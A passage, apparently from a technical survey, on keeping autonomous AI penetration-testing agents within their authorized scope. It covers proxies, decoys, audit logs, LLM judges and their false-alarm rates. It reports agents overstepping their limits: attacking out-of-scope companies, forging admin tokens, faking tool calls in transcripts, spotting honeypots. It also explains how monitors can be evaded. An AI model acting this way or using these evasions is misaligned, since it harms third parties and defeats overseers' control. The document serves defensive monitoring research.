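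A proxy has larger blind spots when another machine makes the connection. If the agent takes over the web server at 10.0.5.12 and runs a command there that opens the payroll database, the proxy handles only the permitted traffic to 10.0.5.12. The same happens when an agent tricks a permitted server into fetching a page, a flaw called server-side request forgery. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in a similar way, through the company's internal software server, Artifactory. To catch these cases, someone has to watch the traffic leaving the permitted machines, which in a client engagement means using the client's own firewall logs. An agent that controls 10.0.5.12 could tamper with a sensor on that machine, but it would have to break into the firewall separately to alter its logs.

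### The right name at the wrong organization

A correct domain name can still lead to a company that hasn't agreed to be tested. For example, help.client.example may be a DNS alias for a server run by the client's support company. If the client has authorized every name ending in client.example, this one passes, and there is no redirect for the monitor to detect. The address check in step 3 would catch it if the client supplied a list of addresses.

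Address lists work badly for shared hosting, though. Companies such as Cloudflare deliver many customers' websites from the same addresses, and the server picks the right site by reading the name inside each request. Permitting the address therefore permits every site behind it. Even the client's own server may host a site that is off limits, as in a *ScopeBench* task with an internal administration site on a shared web server. An agent can connect to the permitted site and write the other site's name inside the encrypted request. To catch this, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic and compare the name in the request with the name used to open the connection. It also has to decrypt traffic to enforce rules about particular pages or operations. Escape does this for GraphQL, a system in which requests to read an account and to delete it can go to the same URL and differ only in their content.

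Paths on the same site can have different owners. Cloudflare lets customers test their own domains but recommends excluding paths that begin with /cdn-cgi/, which Cloudflare operates on its customers' sites.

The list of allowed targets may also be wrong from the start. In Anthropic's first incident, the supposedly fictional target had a real company's domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes this to a human oversight and adds that in one case a model went on to a different site with a similar name. A list of allowed domains copied from the exercise would have blocked the similarly named site but let the agents reach the real company.

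Requiring proof of ownership would have stopped both. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, starts a penetration test only after the customer has added a given text to the target's DNS records or published it on the target site. Irregular could not have done either for a stranger's domain. The check proves control of a domain name, but not of every machine behind it. A client could pass it for help.client.example without owning the support company's server behind that name. AWS leaves customers responsible for having permission to test every system that may be affected.

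Names that the agent discovers during the test are harder still, because nobody has checked them. Escape's strict mode leaves out anything the client did not list, while its recommended mode can automatically add related systems, such as a service that the client's website calls. The recommended mode finds more flaws, but it may well add a system the client doesn't own, such as a payment company's service. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) proposes a compromise in which a small, fast classifier scores each new subdomain against the scope and sends unclear ones to a person. The paper has no measurements of this use. A cautious operator can refuse new names until someone has confirmed the owner, while the agent works on something else.

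### Unauthorized privileges

Clients often hire testers to find out whether an intruder could become an administrator, so an alarm triggered by every privilege gain would go off whenever such a test succeeded. A useful tripwire has to check whose account the agent has gained access to, on which machine, and how.

The easiest thing to check is which machine the agent is acting on. Tests almost never call for taking over the tester's own infrastructure, so new administrator rights there should always set off an alarm. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that OpenAI's agents gained such rights on Artifactory when one of them exchanged a forged administrator token for a properly signed one, and that they had a permanent account by 4 July. After the exchange, a check for invalid tokens would have found nothing wrong, but a monitor could still have caught the new account by comparing it with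 the accounts that staff had requested.

On a client's machines, the monitor needs to combine several sensors:

| Sensor | Where it sits | What it misses | Harmless trigger | Can the agent reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system log of the agent's machine | Beneath the agent's process | Everything the agent does on remote machines | Installing a testing tool | Only by breaking out of its sandbox |
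| Security software on the target | The client's machine | Administrator rights inside a web application | The client's own staff doing maintenance | Yes, once it is an administrator there |
| Identity-service log | The server that issues accounts and tokens | Accounts that exist on one machine only, and stolen tokens that are still valid | A new employee's account | Yes, if it takes over that server |
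| List of known credentials | The harness | Passwords used inside a script or from a captured machine | A client-issued password used on a second permitted system | Not without breaking into the harness |

Few vendors describe anything like the last of these, but it follows from the need to know how the agent got in. The harness would record which passwords the client issued and which the agent found, along with where it found them and what they open. In the invented test, it would mark the payroll password from the dashboard as belonging to a forbidden system and refuse any call that used it. It is less clear whether the agent may use a password it finds for an ordinary employee's account, even on a permitted machine, because the password may open that person's email. The rules of engagement have to state whether the agent may reuse passwords it finds, a question covered by another *ScopeBench*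 task.

CrowdStrike's design would make it easier to spot an agent using a password it found. Its proxy adds credentials to outgoing requests, so the agent never holds them and can't leak them. If a request already contains a password when it reaches the proxy, the agent must have found or guessed it, or received it as part of its task.

None of these sensors can detect the purpose of an action. A judge or a person has to decide from the context whether an agent created an account to prove a flaw or to keep access for later.

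### Data leaving the client

A monitor can detect data theft by checking where the agent sends data against the outbound proxy's existing list of permitted destinations. The check needs to cover DNS as well as web traffic, because an agent that looks up "secretpassword.attacker.example" has sent the password to whoever runs attacker.example, even if the proxy blocks every later web request. Shah reports that Aikido intercepts both kinds of traffic for this reason.

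Data usually leaves the client's system as soon as the agent reads it, because the harness sends the output of each tool call to a model on another company's servers. AWS warns customers that it may process their prompts and results outside the region where it stores their data. Any list of allowed destinations has to include the model's servers, or the agent can't work. So the monitor should also count the data the agent reads from the target, and stop the agent before it reads too much.

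Limits on the number of requests don't detect a wrong target, privilege or data transfer. Escape's *Guardrails for AI Pentesting* sets a default limit of 20 requests a second for 10 hours, which protects a server from overload but allows 720,000 requests. At one customer record per request, an agent could copy a large company's customer list without reaching the limit.

A limit on bytes is better but still imprecise. OpenAI's agents probably would not have exceeded a ten-megabyte limit when they read 956 stored secrets, since a password or key rarely takes up more than a few kilobytes. An agent downloading a website's images might well exceed it. A limit on records, such as five customers or one password, matches the harm more closely, but the monitor then has to recognize a record in whatever format the target returns. The proxy or harness should count both bytes and records, because an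 agent could alter a counter on its own machine.

Monitors recognize sensitive data by searching for patterns, such as digits that pass the checksum used on payment cards. Test systems are full of fake card numbers and sample passwords, which set off the same alarm. Inspectra, a platform by Noumi and colleagues, reduces these false alarms by giving a low score to obvious placeholders and a high score to strings that look random or match a known provider's format. An agent can evade pattern matching without tampering with the sensor by compressing or encrypting the data before sending it.

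Knowing what the agent did earlier would then help the monitor. *ActPlane* (2026) points out that many rules depend on the order of events or the flow of data, which a check on single tool calls cannot detect. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a password file and to upload a report, but not to upload anything made from the password file. *ActPlane* enforces such rules in the operating system, where it can follow data from one program to another. To catch slow leaks, *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) proposes keeping a running estimate of how much an agent has leaked over a whole conversation, so that many small disclosures add up.

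The surest protection is for the agent to need very little data to prove a flaw. When AWS's agent finds an SQL injection flaw, it reads the database's version number as proof. Strike, another vendor, by default shows that access is possible but extracts nothing, and goes further only if the client has expressly authorized it.

A test report can discourage this restraint if it rates flaws by demonstrated damage. In dos Santos (2026), *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, a flaw that the agent has reached but not used to read data scores at most 6.9 out of 10, while one it has used to read data can score 8.9. This gives an agent or tester a reason to copy data so that a finding is rated as serious. To address this, the paper records potential damage as a separate score, so the client still learns how bad the flaw could be.

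### Decoys

*Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* describes a honeytoken as data whose only purpose is to raise an alert when someone accesses it. A common kind is a fake password that grants no access. Defenders like decoys because ordinary users have no reason to touch them, so an alert usually means an intruder. The service that receives the password acts as the sensor, and it can be far from any machine the agent controls.

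Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested this against AI agents. The target was a mock database service with a debugging page that leaked a working key. At first, the decoys lay elsewhere on the site. The agent ignored them in both sessions, took the real key and exported the records in six web requests. For the main experiment, Ghifiardi put a decoy key on the debugging page itself and ran 60 sessions with a different, smaller model:

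| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent exported real records | Sessions in which the system cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Shows a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak accounted for all of the prevention, and the decoy added detection. The decoy failed in one session, when the agent read the page but never used the decoy key. These were small models attacking one artificial target, so the 95% detection rate may not hold for stronger agents. The finding about placement is more likely to hold, because an agent with a working key has no reason to look for others.

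Stronger agents may also recognize decoys. *PHANTOM* (2026) notes that fake credentials made from a template often lack the naming habits and other details of the organization they supposedly come from. In *Rouxii* (2026), agents correctly identified 19% of honeypots (decoy systems) by default and 97% when their prompt described the telltale signs. An agent that avoids a decoy may still attack a real system that is off limits, so the absence of decoy alerts is weak evidence that the agent is staying within its permitted targets.

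In an authorized test, an agent that uses a decoy in the permitted range may be acting correctly, because a penetration tester is supposed to try the passwords it finds. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) recommends leaving text files that point to a decoy service, because agents tend to investigate them. But a client would want a tester to investigate such files. Even agents with no hacking task can set off decoys. In one of Ghifiardi's later trials, an agent doing legitimate work used the decoy it found on the debugging page instead of the right key in its instructions, and the system cut it off. Tracebit, which sells decoys, also reports that companies' own approved agents have been setting them off.

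Decoys therefore work best where the rules of engagement clearly forbid using them. In the invented test, the client could replace the payroll password on the dashboard with a fake one. If the agent tries the fake password on the payroll database, the operator learns of the forbidden login attempt and no payroll data is at risk.

Decoys can also show how far an agent has got. In *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach*, Cox (2026) suggests a decoy for each stage of the attack. A fake credential that only an administrator can read would reveal that an agent had gained administrator rights on a machine. A fake software library on the open internet and a unique password for each agent would together reveal which agent had left its sandbox. Cox works for Tracebit and concedes that a vendor would naturally think such decoys hard to avoid. Nobody has tested how many of the decoys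 OpenAI's agents would have touched.

### Keeping sensors out of the agent's reach

A sensor is of little use if the agent can tamper with it, as some of OpenAI's agents did when they faked tool calls in their transcripts.

CrowdStrike deals with this by running the agent as a restricted process under a supervisor program outside the sandbox. The supervisor applies the restrictions before the agent starts, and nothing can loosen them for that process afterwards. It also runs the proxy and writes the log. If the configuration fails to load, the agent doesn't run. CrowdStrike acknowledges that a kernel flaw could still let an agent out, so it puts all of this inside a separate virtual machine on an isolated network.

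The log needs protection too. In a hash chain, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so a changed or deleted entry no longer matches its neighbours. But an agent that can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint. Regularly sending copies of the fingerprints to a system the agent can't reach would expose the change. The harness studied by dos Santos has a hash chain, and its tests detect altered, removed and reordered entries, but the outside copies exist only as a design.

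A proxy is a server that an agent might attack, as Artifactory was. It should therefore do as little as possible, hold only the credentials it needs, and send its alerts to a separate system.

### Which proposals have results

Most of the 2026 proposals for enforcing scope in the harness describe a design, and few report how well it works:

| Proposal | What its authors ran or observed | What they describe without results |
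|---|---|---|
| Noumi and colleagues: mediator for every call | A working platform | How often agents tried to leave the scope, and how often the mediator stopped them |
| dos Santos: signed authorization | Six checks of the authorization, and tests of the log | Tests with redirects, DNS changes, aliases and new subdomains |
| CrowdStrike: seven layers of containment | A working system, with no known escapes | The number of runs, and which layers were active in them |
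| Shah: network-level scope | One blocked request to production | Measured rates of straying or wrongful blocking |
| Ghifiardi: decoys that cut off the agent | 60 controlled sessions and some smaller trials | Performance with large models or real applications |
| Cox: decoys for each stage of an attack | None | The whole scheme |

CrowdStrike's record is encouraging, but its standard policy allows web requests only to the agent's own machine and the containers on it, which suits practice targets. A client engagement needs exceptions for the client's systems, and those exceptions introduce the hard cases about redirects and ownership.

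The most informative result comes from dos Santos, who developed the tested harness and reported a failure in it. The client grants authorization in a signed file that lists the permitted systems and an expiry date, and the agent can't extend that authorization. The harness rejected an altered file and one signed with the wrong key, flagged an expired file, and removed an unauthorized machine from the agent's target list. But when the operator named an unauthorized system as the main target of the test, the harness began reconnaissance on it and logged the start as allowed. The harness checked targets the agent might add but not the main target the operator had set, and the same gap led Anthropic's agents to attack a real company. These tests need no language model, so an operator can run them on any harness before an engagement begins.

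## How often are a scope monitor's alarms right?

A target list shows which addresses are permitted, but not whether an agent that may read a helpdesk ticket may also reassign it to itself. A monitor has to interpret the client's instructions to decide that, and the usual candidate is a language-model judge. The best public evidence on judges for offensive security work is *ScopeJudge*, in which about half of the alerts from one recommended judge were right. Its tasks were designed to tempt agents out of scope, so violations were common. Violations are probably much rarer in ordinary client work and, if so, most alerts there would be false.

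### Testing judges on recorded runs

Caldwell and colleagues started with 100 recorded runs in which agents built on five different models attempted the 30 *ScopeBench* tasks. Each run had between 6 and 170 tool calls, with an average of 49 and a total of 4,897 across all runs.

Five professional penetration testers, all of whom co-wrote the paper, labelled every call as permitted or a violation. They saw the instructions and everything the agent had done up to that point, including its reasoning. They judged each call separately, so one violation didn't make the calls after it violations. The majority label was treated as correct, which made 7.7% of the calls (about 380) violations.

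The researchers then replayed the runs to eight judge models, which had to allow or reject each call before seeing its result. Each judge did this five times, with a different amount of information each time:

1. a general policy and the proposed call
2. the same, plus the client's instructions, including the scope
3. the same, plus a list of the agent's earlier calls
4. the same, plus summaries of what those calls returned
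5. the full record, including the agent's reasoning

This produced 195,880 decisions and cost about $812. The study excluded roughly 1,400 cases in which the judge's answer was unreadable. A live gate couldn't do that, because it would have to either run or refuse each call.

The judges worked on recordings, so a rejection had no effect on what the agent did next. In a live test, the agent would have received the refusal and tried something else, or the operator might have ended the run at the first violation. The results therefore measure how accurately a judge classifies single calls, and are weaker evidence of how an engagement would go with a judge in place.

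### How far the experts agreed

Simple agreement is a poor measure when violations are rare. Two testers who each picked 7.7% of the calls at random would agree about 86% of the time, mostly because both would leave the same calls alone. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The five testers had a kappa of 0.64, on a scale where 0 means people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 means they always agree. By convention, a kappa of 0.64 counts as substantial agreement. It implies that a typical pair of testers agreed on roughly 95% of calls.

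Caldwell and colleagues also compared each tester with the majority of the other four, using a measure called F1. It combines precision (the share of alerts that are right) and recall (the share of violations caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A monitor that flagged every call would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.077, so its F1 would be 0.14. The testers' average F1 was 0.78, with individual scores between 0.63 and 0.89. The study uses 0.78 as its benchmark because a judge can hardly be expected to match the experts better than they match one another.

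The testers disagreed on 11.9% of the calls. That is about 580 calls, well above the roughly 380 that a majority considered violations. Whether an alert is right therefore often depends on who judges it. An alert on a call that two of the five testers would have stopped still counts as false, although an operator might have wanted to review it.

### What the judges caught

The table shows the results when judges had the general policy, the client's instructions and the proposed call, but no history.

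| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of calls flagged | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 94% | 18.8% | $4.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 91% | 24.6% | $1.84 |
| Trinity Large | 28% | 87% | 24.1% | $0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 35% | 87% | 19.1% | $1.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 81% | 14.7% | $2.03 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 39% | 80% | 15.9% | $0.77 |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 79% | 15.1% | $1.38 |
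| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 33% | 60% | 14.0% | $1.30 |

Showing the judge the agent's earlier calls didn't reliably help. GLM-5.2 caught more violations and its alerts became more precise. Sonnet 4.6's alerts also became more precise, but the share of violations it caught fell from 81% to 43%. Haiku 4.5 fell from 91% to 59%, and its precision dropped slightly. An operator can't assume that more context makes a judge safer, and has to test the particular combination of model and context.

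GLM-5.2 with the full record had the highest F1, 0.66. This was well below the experts' average, but slightly above the score of the tester who agreed least with the others. Using the full record instead of a list of earlier calls almost doubled the cost and raised F1 by less than 0.02.

Caldwell and colleagues recommend two settings. One is a cheaper compromise, and the other is for clients who can't tolerate a missed violation.

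| | GLM-5.2, with instructions and earlier calls | Claude Opus 4.8, with instructions only |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Recall | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Share of calls flagged | 13.3% | 18.8% |
| Alerts in an average run of 49 calls | 6.5 | 9.2 |
| Share of permitted calls flagged | 7.2% | 12.5% |
| Cost per call | $0.0032 | $0.0042 |

The study doesn't report the false-alarm rate (the share of permitted calls flagged), but it can be calculated from the other figures. Out of 1,000 calls, 77 would be violations, and GLM-5.2 would catch 67 of them. Half of its alerts are false (a precision of 0.50), so it would also flag about 67 of the 923 permitted calls, or about 7%.

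Over the whole set of calls, Opus 4.8 would catch about 26 more violations than GLM-5.2 and raise about 240 more false alarms, or about nine extra false alarms for each extra catch. Catching a login to a payroll database is worth that many interruptions, but catching a request for a harmless page is not.

The judge costs about 16 cents for an average run with GLM-5.2 and 21 cents with Opus 4.8. Most of the expense comes from having people answer the alerts.

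These figures come from one set of tasks, nearly all about web applications and all in English. The study ran each judge once per setting and gives no margins of error. The recall of 87% would be uncertain by about three percentage points either way if the calls were independent, but violations cluster in particular runs, so the real uncertainty is larger. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini also powered the agents in 40 of the 100 runs and may have been lenient when judging their own work, but neither recommended judge has this problem.

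### Why the general policy caught almost nothing

When the judges had only the general policy and the proposed call, GLM-5.2 caught no violations. The median judge caught 0.5%, and the best, GPT-5.4 mini, caught 25%. Caldwell and colleagues conclude that a static policy is "structurally insufficient" for enforcing scope.

That is a fair verdict on the policy they tested, which they print in full. Under that policy, the judge should allow a call only if it stays within what "the instruction" authorizes, but in this part of the test the judge didn't receive the instruction. The policy doesn't list any machines, accounts or forbidden functions. In the helpdesk task, the judge would have received a web request containing a ticket number and a new owner, but nothing showing that the client had forbidden changes of ownership.

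A target list written for each engagement is also fixed before the agent starts, but it contains the information that the judges lacked. The result therefore isn't evidence against such a list.

Work outside security testing suggests that fixed rules can enforce scope once someone has written it down. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studies agents that share infrastructure, such as several coding agents using one build system, where each agent has the technical permissions to change things that belong to another. The detector, which uses no model, looks up who is responsible for each resource in a written record and counts any change outside an agent's own assignment as a violation. It is easier to record who is responsible for a build server than what a clause like "Do not disrupt the business" forbids, so this approach would cover only part of a client's rules.

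*ScopeBench* gives the strongest argument for using a judge. In its experiments, agents left the scope in an estimated 558 runs. In 273 of these, a simple text search could confirm the violation because the agent had obtained a secret flag that lay outside the scope. The other 285 runs left no flag to search for. According to the paper, detecting those with rules would require a list of every forbidden machine, alias, account and operation for each task, which would be a lot of work for the task writers.

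The benchmark's designers wrote a grading rubric for each task that lists the forbidden systems, identities and operations. The paper doesn't test how many violations a set of rules based on these rubrics would catch. Such rules would probably be good at catching access to forbidden machines. A client's list would be worse at catching the use of features like the helpdesk's internal reassignment function, because the designers knew about that function in advance and a client may not know that its website has one.

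### How precision falls when violations are rare

This formula gives a judge's precision at any base rate (the share of calls that are violations):

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The table applies this to GLM-5.2, assuming that it still catches 87.2% of violations and wrongly flags 7.2% of permitted calls.

| Share of calls that are violations | Violations caught per 10,000 calls | False alarms per 10,000 calls | Precision |
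|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7% (as in the test) | 671 | 665 | 50% |
| 1% | 87 | 713 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 719 | 1.2% |

At the lowest violation rate, the operator would still get more than half as many alerts as in the test, but only about one in 80 would be right. For half of the alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.09%, about 80 times lower than it is. Even perfect recall would raise the judge's precision to only 1.4%.

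Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. Attacks are a tiny share of the activity on a computer system, so false alarms are the main limit on a detector's performance. Security operations centres have had to deal with these false alarms ever since.

Results in *ScopeBench* show how a judge's precision depends on how common violations are. The benchmark's own judge, which assesses whole runs, wrongly flagged 9 of the 26 clean runs (35%) among the 100 runs from *ScopeJudge*. Its precision was still 89%, because the other 74 runs all contained violations. On a later sample, the judge wrongly flagged only about 10% of clean runs, but its precision fell to 72% because only about a fifth of the runs in that population contained violations.

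The calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate stays the same in other work, and it may not. The whole-run judge's errors on the first 100 runs were mostly on borderline cases. Eight of its nine false alarms were on runs that one or two of the experts had also flagged. If agents in ordinary client work spend less time near a boundary, a judge may raise fewer false alarms there. But a client's network is messier than a practice website, and the client's instructions may well be vaguer. Nobody has published a measurement from real engagements, so the 11% and the 1.2% are best read as a warning about how large the effect could be.

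A second check could help if it made different mistakes. GLM-5.2 is about 12 times as likely to flag a violation as a permitted call, so each alert multiplies the odds of a violation by about 12. At a base rate of 1%, one alert raises the odds from 1 to 99 to about 12 to 99, which is the 11% in the table. If a second, independent judge with the same accuracy also flagged the call, the odds would rise by another factor of 12 and the probability to about 60%. Requiring both judges to flag a call would, however, lower recall to 76%.

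Noumi and colleagues make the same argument about automatic scoring of attacks on AI models, and warn that the benefit disappears when the two scorers' errors are correlated. This is a serious risk with scope judges, because two language models that read the same ambiguous instruction are likely to misjudge the same calls. A judge and a network log would probably make a better pair, since the log records where a request actually went.

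### How often agents leave their scope

To know where a real engagement falls in the table, an operator would need the rate of violations in client work, and no one has published it per call. The most careful estimates come from *ScopeBench*, which ran eight models 180 times each with a stated scope:

| Model | Runs that reached the goal when no scope applied | Runs that left the scope when one applied |
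|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 66% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 68% | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 45% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44% | 39% |
| Trinity Large | 12% | 13% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12% | 24% |

Correcting for the judge's false alarms lowers the range from 13–66% to about 4–62%. Even the corrected rates are upper bounds for each model, because the tasks offered no permitted way to reach the goal. The two weakest models may also have low rates partly because they seldom got far enough to break a rule. Average rates differed by only 0.4 percentage points between scopes written as a short casual message and those written as a formal document with numbered rules, although Opus 4.8 left the scope more often with the casual version.

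These figures are shares of runs, but a gate checks individual calls. In *ScopeJudge*, runs with any violations had about five on average. If the same held for Opus 4.8, which left the scope in 30% of its runs, about 3% of all its calls would be violations, and about 28% of GLM-5.2's alerts on those calls would be right. So with a better-behaved agent, most of the judge's alerts would be false, even on tasks designed to tempt the agent out of scope.

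The 2026 incidents give some idea of rates outside a benchmark, though each organization counted something different. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, according to Wijk and colleagues. AISI counted 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic counted 6 of 141,006. At a rate close to Anthropic's, almost every alert from a judge such as GLM-5.2 would be false.

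Other reports show that agents stray out of scope but don't measure how often. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an attacking agent that couldn't get into its intended targets attacked the platform hosting the exercise and the defending agent's machine instead. The researchers had to add both to the list of forbidden targets. The only figure from a commercial service is Aikido's unexplained 5%.

Even a perfect scope monitor would raise no alarm when an agent does harm within its scope. In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Ho ran four models against two practice systems on which every service was a permitted target. On a business website, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini called up personal records 21,619 times, counting repeats. A simulated water-treatment plant passed only 17% of its availability and safety checks while Claude Haiku was testing it. Ho ran each model only once per system,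 so this small pilot gives little evidence about which model is safer. But a client who relies on a scope monitor alone would not learn of either problem, and needs separate limits on records read and services disrupted.

### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm takes some of the operator's time even if the monitor only sends an alert. If the monitor pauses the agent, the agent also has to wait, and at GLM-5.2's rate this would happen needlessly about three times in an average run. Caldwell and colleagues measured the price of a judge's decisions but not how long they take, so the delay to calls that a judge allows is also unknown.

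Some attacks fail if they are paused. Suppose the agent has logged in to the web server at 10.0.5.12 with a session that expires after ten minutes, and the judge holds its next call until the operator returns from lunch. By then the session has expired, so the call won't work even if the operator approves it. The agent has to log in again, and it may not be able to if the first login depended on a one-time code or a brief error in the server.

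A wrongful block can also hide a flaw from the client. The agent may drop a promising lead after the refusal. If its report lists no flaw on that server, the client will think the server withstood an attack that never took place. The report should list every refused call so a person can test those points by hand.

In a capability evaluation, wrongful blocks make a model look less capable than it is, so the developer might release it with too few safeguards. An alert that leaves the agent running distorts the result much less than a block does. A gate that blocks only connections to outside systems should also distort it little, because the model can solve the exercise without those connections.

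No study has measured how many legitimate findings a gate prevents. *ScopeBench* suggests using its tasks to compare gates and other controls, but its current tasks have no permitted solution, so they can't show whether a gate prevents legitimate findings. Planned tasks with both a permitted and a forbidden route would make that comparison possible.

The most lasting harm from false alarms may be that people loosen the rule. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, kept asking for permission, some users switched to a mode without any enforced limits. A "sizable minority" of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Others approved requests they did not fully understand. A tester tired of alerts about subdomains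 could similarly permit every name that ends in the client's domain, which would stop the false alarms but also the correct ones about names that lead to another company's server.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm an action could do, so choosing whether to allow the action, ask a human or block it requires a separate rule.

### Would OpenAI's monitors have caught the attack on Hugging Face?

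OpenAI had two kinds of AI monitor that it did not run on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack, and it has since claimed both would have worked.

In auto-review, a second model checks an agent's request to act outside its sandbox before the harness carries it out. OpenAI later tested this on records of the attack. Its technical report states that in "preliminary experiments" auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), a shorter account published alongside the report, says it would have flagged "a multitude" of them. Neither gives the number of runs, the exact share of dangerous actions flagged, or the number of harmless actions that would also have been flagged. OpenAI also doesn't explain which calls it submitted for review. In normal use, auto-review checks only requests to leave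 the sandbox, which are a small share of all calls.

The other is a chain-of-thought monitor, a model that reads the reasoning an agent writes as it works, along with its actions. According to OpenAI, the version now in use would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The team could then have prevented the break-in by stopping the run. But OpenAI also says that, for its investigation, it used hindsight to improve the monitor's recall for this type of behaviour. If the version now in use includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on the same events it had been adjusted to find, and it may do less well on the next incident.

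OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate with either claim. Without one, the claims don't show that the monitors would have been useful, because a monitor that paged someone about every hacking agent would also have caught this attack. The filters OpenAI uses to keep customers from doing dangerous hacking come close to that. OpenAI reports that they would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, even though hacking was the assigned task. Such a filter would have stopped the authorized exercise along with the attack, and it can't be used to distinguish a hacking agent that has left its scope from one that hasn't. This also weakens a bolder statement from OpenAI, made before the release of its Astra model, that its production safeguards "would have prevented" the incident, since they might have done so by preventing the whole evaluation.

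The closest available figure to a false-alarm rate comes from ordinary programming. Trębacz and colleagues tested auto-review on requests that OpenAI's staff had approved themselves, and it approved 99.1% of them. If the staff were always right, its false-alarm rate was 0.9%, about an eighth of GLM-5.2's. In a separate test on invented cases of overeager agents, auto-review caught 90.3%. Together, these figures give a precision of about 50% when 1% of requests are violations and about 9% when 0.1% are. That would be a large improvement on the judges in *ScopeJudge*, but it probably wouldn't carry over to attack work, because guessing passwords and breaking into servers are rarely part of a programming agent's job but make up most of a hacking agent's.

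OpenAI's other remedies would make violations rarer, which would also make a larger share of alarms false. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and harness it uses in its products could cut attacks on out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. If an agent's violations fell from 7.7% of calls to 0.077%, GLM-5.2's precision would fall from 50% to just under 1%. The client would be much safer, but because nearly every alarm would be false, the operator would have far more reason to ignore the next one.

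Fortune (2026) also questions whether AI can monitor an agent's chain of thought, citing the mistakes that AI agents made when they analysed the transcripts for the outside investigators. But explaining what hundreds of agents did over several days is harder than noticing that one of them has written that its target is unauthorized, as many of them did.

Newer models' reasoning may also be harder to monitor, which is a more serious problem. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes GPT-6 Astra's documentation, which reports "a substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning. A result based on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model from the same summer may therefore not hold for the agents OpenAI tests next.

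Tens of thousands of agents took part in the July evaluations. If the monitor had sent a false page for one in every hundred agents, the security team would have received hundreds of false pages along with the correct one. In June, the team had already let a run continue after a single correct alert. OpenAI has since used its monitors to search millions of past runs for misbehaviour, so it could probably calculate and publish how many of their alerts were false.

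## What do security operations centres show about working from alarms?

Security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organization's systems and investigate security alerts, have worked from mostly false alarms for decades. Researchers have interviewed these teams, counted their alerts and tested their decisions, but have done hardly any comparable research on people who supervise hacking agents. The two jobs differ because a SOC looks for intruders, while an agent's operator checks whether an authorized agent has gone too far.

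### From sensor events to a response

Sensors on a company's network and machines record events such as logins, connections and new programs. Software compares these events with detection rules, which describe suspicious patterns, and raises an alert when one matches. A central system collects the alerts and can combine related ones. Analysts then triage the alerts, quickly deciding which ones deserve investigation. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe the usual division of labour. Tier 1 analysts do triage, tier 2 investigates the incidents tier 1 passes on, and tier 3 searches for hidden intruders and reconstructs past attacks.

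A security operations centre (SOC) may respond to an alarm by blocking an address or disconnecting a machine, but a SOC that works for other companies often can't do this itself. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) quotes an analyst at one such SOC: "We don't have the authority to shut down communications."

A November 2021 attack on the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a US research centre, shows how long the steps can take. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses the centre's alerts. At 03:42, an attacker got into a server through a database account that had no password. The break-in raised no alert. The first alert came two minutes later, when the server began scanning machines outside the centre. An automatic system blocked the attacker's probes of other internal machines, but the server kept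 attacking outside machines and set off about 1,100 alerts. An analyst recognized the incident at 07:11, nearly three and a half hours after the first alert, and immediately cut the server off.

The time of day probably contributed to the delay. Attacks on the centre started more often outside working hours, but the SOC discovered most of them during the working day, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning. The SOC operates around the clock, with fewer people at night.

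### Where the 99% comes from

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and then interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, mostly in Britain. The 99% in their paper's title is a lead analyst's estimate, not a measured rate. "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives," the analyst said, adding that the team still had to look at them all. In the survey, 14 of the 20 practitioners agreed that their tools often produced false positives, but estimates of how often varied widely. One practitioner reported a real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 in every 200.

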